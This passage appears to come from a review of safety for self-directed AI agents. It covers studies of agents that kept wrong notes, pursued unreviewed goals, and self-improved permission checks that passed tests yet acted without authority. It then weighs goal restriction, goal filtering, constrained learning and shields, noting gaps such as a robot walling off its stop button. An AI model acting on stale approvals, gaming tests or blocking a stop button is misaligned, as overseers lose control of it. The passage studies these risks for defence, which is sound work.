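| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest hill | 10.3 | 3.5 |

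The improvement came from the agents' notes. One agent had noted that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and when the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, its average fell from six towers to two. Some of the notes were wrong, though. One agent had written that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Another wrote that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its later self not to waste time on it. Jumping did work, but that agent never stood on a raised platform.

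This is direct, small-scale evidence of drift in a form that people can read and correct. An experience-trained agent would store the same mistake in its weights. Agents in the study also pursued goals that nobody had reviewed. One threw the ring into the sea, where it stayed until the hourly reset, and a real warehouse has no such reset.

Several agents discovered that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. The designers did not know their simulator allowed this, which a coding model had added while writing its code. When the researchers erased the trick from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest hill.

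The study's implications for agents that start from random weights are less clear. The instructions described Eko as curious and easily bored, but five copies without that description took up a similar range of activities. The agents' ideas, which included bowling, sundials and a Christmas tree, obviously came from human culture. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up a much narrower range of activities, so the starting model matters a great deal. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions, and recommend confining such play to closed simulations with extra monitoring.

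### Approvals that go out of date

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to safety as a system repeatedly changes itself. They started with a small, correct program that checks whether a request has permission before acting on it. In each generation, a language model wrote two new versions, usually to reduce running costs. Tests determined which versions were acceptable, and a fixed rule selected the one to run next. Neither the goal nor the language model's weights changed, so this system is much less open-ended than an autotelic agent.

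One typical improvement, which passed every test, was to store a permission and recheck it only when its version number changed. After four generations, the researchers introduced permissions that depend on someone else's permission. Revoking that other permission did not change the local version number, so the improved program kept acting without authority. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 were now unsafe, while the original program was still correct.

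The language models could often repair the fault, but the repair was not always used. In a further test, a system that ranked stored programs by their old scores kept running an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive in each of those 22 runs contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs reduced that number to zero on the researchers' main tests, but three of the 48 programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

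Another common rule had a similar effect. If every new version fails its tests, the system keeps the current one, even if that one has failed too. In all 14 cases where this happened with two of the language models, the unsafe program stayed in use. Returning to the original program restored safety every time. Rewriting the original instead of the faulty version also helped. From the same 42 failures, six generations of edits to the faulty program left 14 unsafe, and edits to the original left one.

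Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must reduce the third, but they do not measure this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can be small. Two of their stricter procedures ended with fully correct programs that cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing.

Engineers could apply the rule of retesting before each deployment to an experience-trained robot, since it requires only tests and stored copies of the policy. The robot's original policy was random, so they could not fall back on it. They would have to use a later copy that passes the current tests, or stop the robot if none does. They would also need to notice that the tests had become incomplete, which was easy for Zhang and colleagues because they introduced the change themselves.

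### Controlling which goals the agent sets

The most direct way to control an autotelic agent is to restrict the space its goals come from. For example, engineers might let a robot choose only target positions for crates inside one loading bay. This requires some careful design at the start but no further human input. The restriction keeps working as the robot moves from goal to goal, as long as the goal space stays fixed. But many autotelic agents learn their own goal descriptions, so an update may change what an existing restriction means. Restricting the goal space also limits what the robot can learn, and doesn't control how it gets a crate to an allowed position.

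Engineers could instead let the robot propose any goal and then filter the proposals. A person or a vision-language model could look at an image of the intended result and reject the goal if, for example, it would block a fire exit. Each new kind of goal needs judgement from a person or from a model with a human prior, and somebody has to translate the robot's goals into images or words. The filter adapts to new goals better than a fixed restriction does, provided the judge understands them. However, goals that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as they were for the NetHack agent that learned to hallucinate the character it was supposed to find. An approval can also expire, as the permission checks did.

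OMNI, a method that Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to identify which tasks are worthwhile for an agent to practice. Learning progress alone cannot distinguish a valuable new skill from another slight variation on an old one. OMNI therefore gives the language model a list of tasks the agent can already do, prompts it to pick others that would be interestingly different, and directs practice to those on which the agent is also making progress. Because the language model supplies the human prior about what is worthwhile, nobody has to review individual goals, and the agent itself can start from random weights.

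The language model can judge new tasks if somebody can describe them in words. But OMNI was designed to avoid trivial tasks, and a dangerous goal may be very interesting, so developers would have to ask about safety separately. Sheth and colleagues add that such models only approximate human judgement, so a system that optimises for them may produce things that are novel but uninformative or misleading. A language model might also reject a good strategy from the robot because it looks like a mistake, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did at first.

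People could also teach the agent directly, by suggesting goals, demonstrating them or choosing which behaviour it should build on. Ecoffet and colleagues cite foxes, which breeders made tame in only 30 generations, as evidence that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. They contrast this with the cane toads that Australia released to control a pest, which failed to control it and caused ecological havoc. Teaching can keep up with changing goals as long as people continue it, but continued teaching is expensive. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of teaching needed by using reward models trained on human comparisons, though these become unreliable as behaviour moves away from what people have compared. The agent would also need a reason to keep practising a taught behaviour once it stops getting better at it.

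### Limits that do not depend on the goal

Engineers may find it easier to state what the robot must never do than to judge everything it might want to do. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the cost of harm separate from the reward:

maximise average total reward, subject to average total cost ≤ d

Suppose an agent's cost is the number of seconds it spends within a metre of a moving worker, and the limit d is 2 seconds per shift. A common method trains the policy on reward − λ × cost. The weight λ rises after a shift with a cost above d and falls after one with a cost below d, as with Overman and Bayati's adjustable impact penalty.

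People supply a definition of harm, a way to measure it and a limit. None of these depends on the robot's goal, so the same constraint can apply to every goal the robot invents. But the robot's ability to satisfy the constraint may not transfer as easily to a new goal. A penalty weight that kept crate-stacking safe may be too low for racing down an aisle, and the method detects this only after the robot has exceeded the limit. The limit also applies to an average, so nine shifts with no measured harm and one with a measured harm of 20 would exactly meet a limit of 2 per shift.

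A shield checks each action before the robot takes it, using a model of what could follow, and blocks any action that might leave the robot unable to stay safe. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared and a worker may walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, it takes one second and one metre to stop, while the worker covers 1.5 metres, so the shield must keep them at least 2.5 metres apart. At 1 metre per second, one metre is enough. If the worker is two metres away, the shield allows the slower speed and blocks the faster one, whether the robot is delivering a parcel or pursuing a goal it set itself.

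This calculation needs no human data about the robot's behaviour, but people must specify what counts as unsafe and supply a sufficiently accurate model. Of all these methods, a shield depends least on the robot's goals, though it still depends heavily on what the robot can do. A shield designed for a robot that only drives would not stop it from throwing a crate, and Eko's mid-jump throws show that even the designers of a simulated world may not know everything that is possible in it.

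Engineers could let the shield learn as well. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, and using statistical confidence bounds to decide how far the agent may go. The robot might try lifting a crate slightly higher than before, but only if the crate will not fall even on a pessimistic estimate. This works best when small changes in behaviour have small effects. It slows learning, and the agent could not try a skill very different from its old ones until somebody tested it separately. A shield also cannot block a harm that its definition leaves out. For example, a shield that only stops the robot from touching people would let it wall off the stop button with crates.
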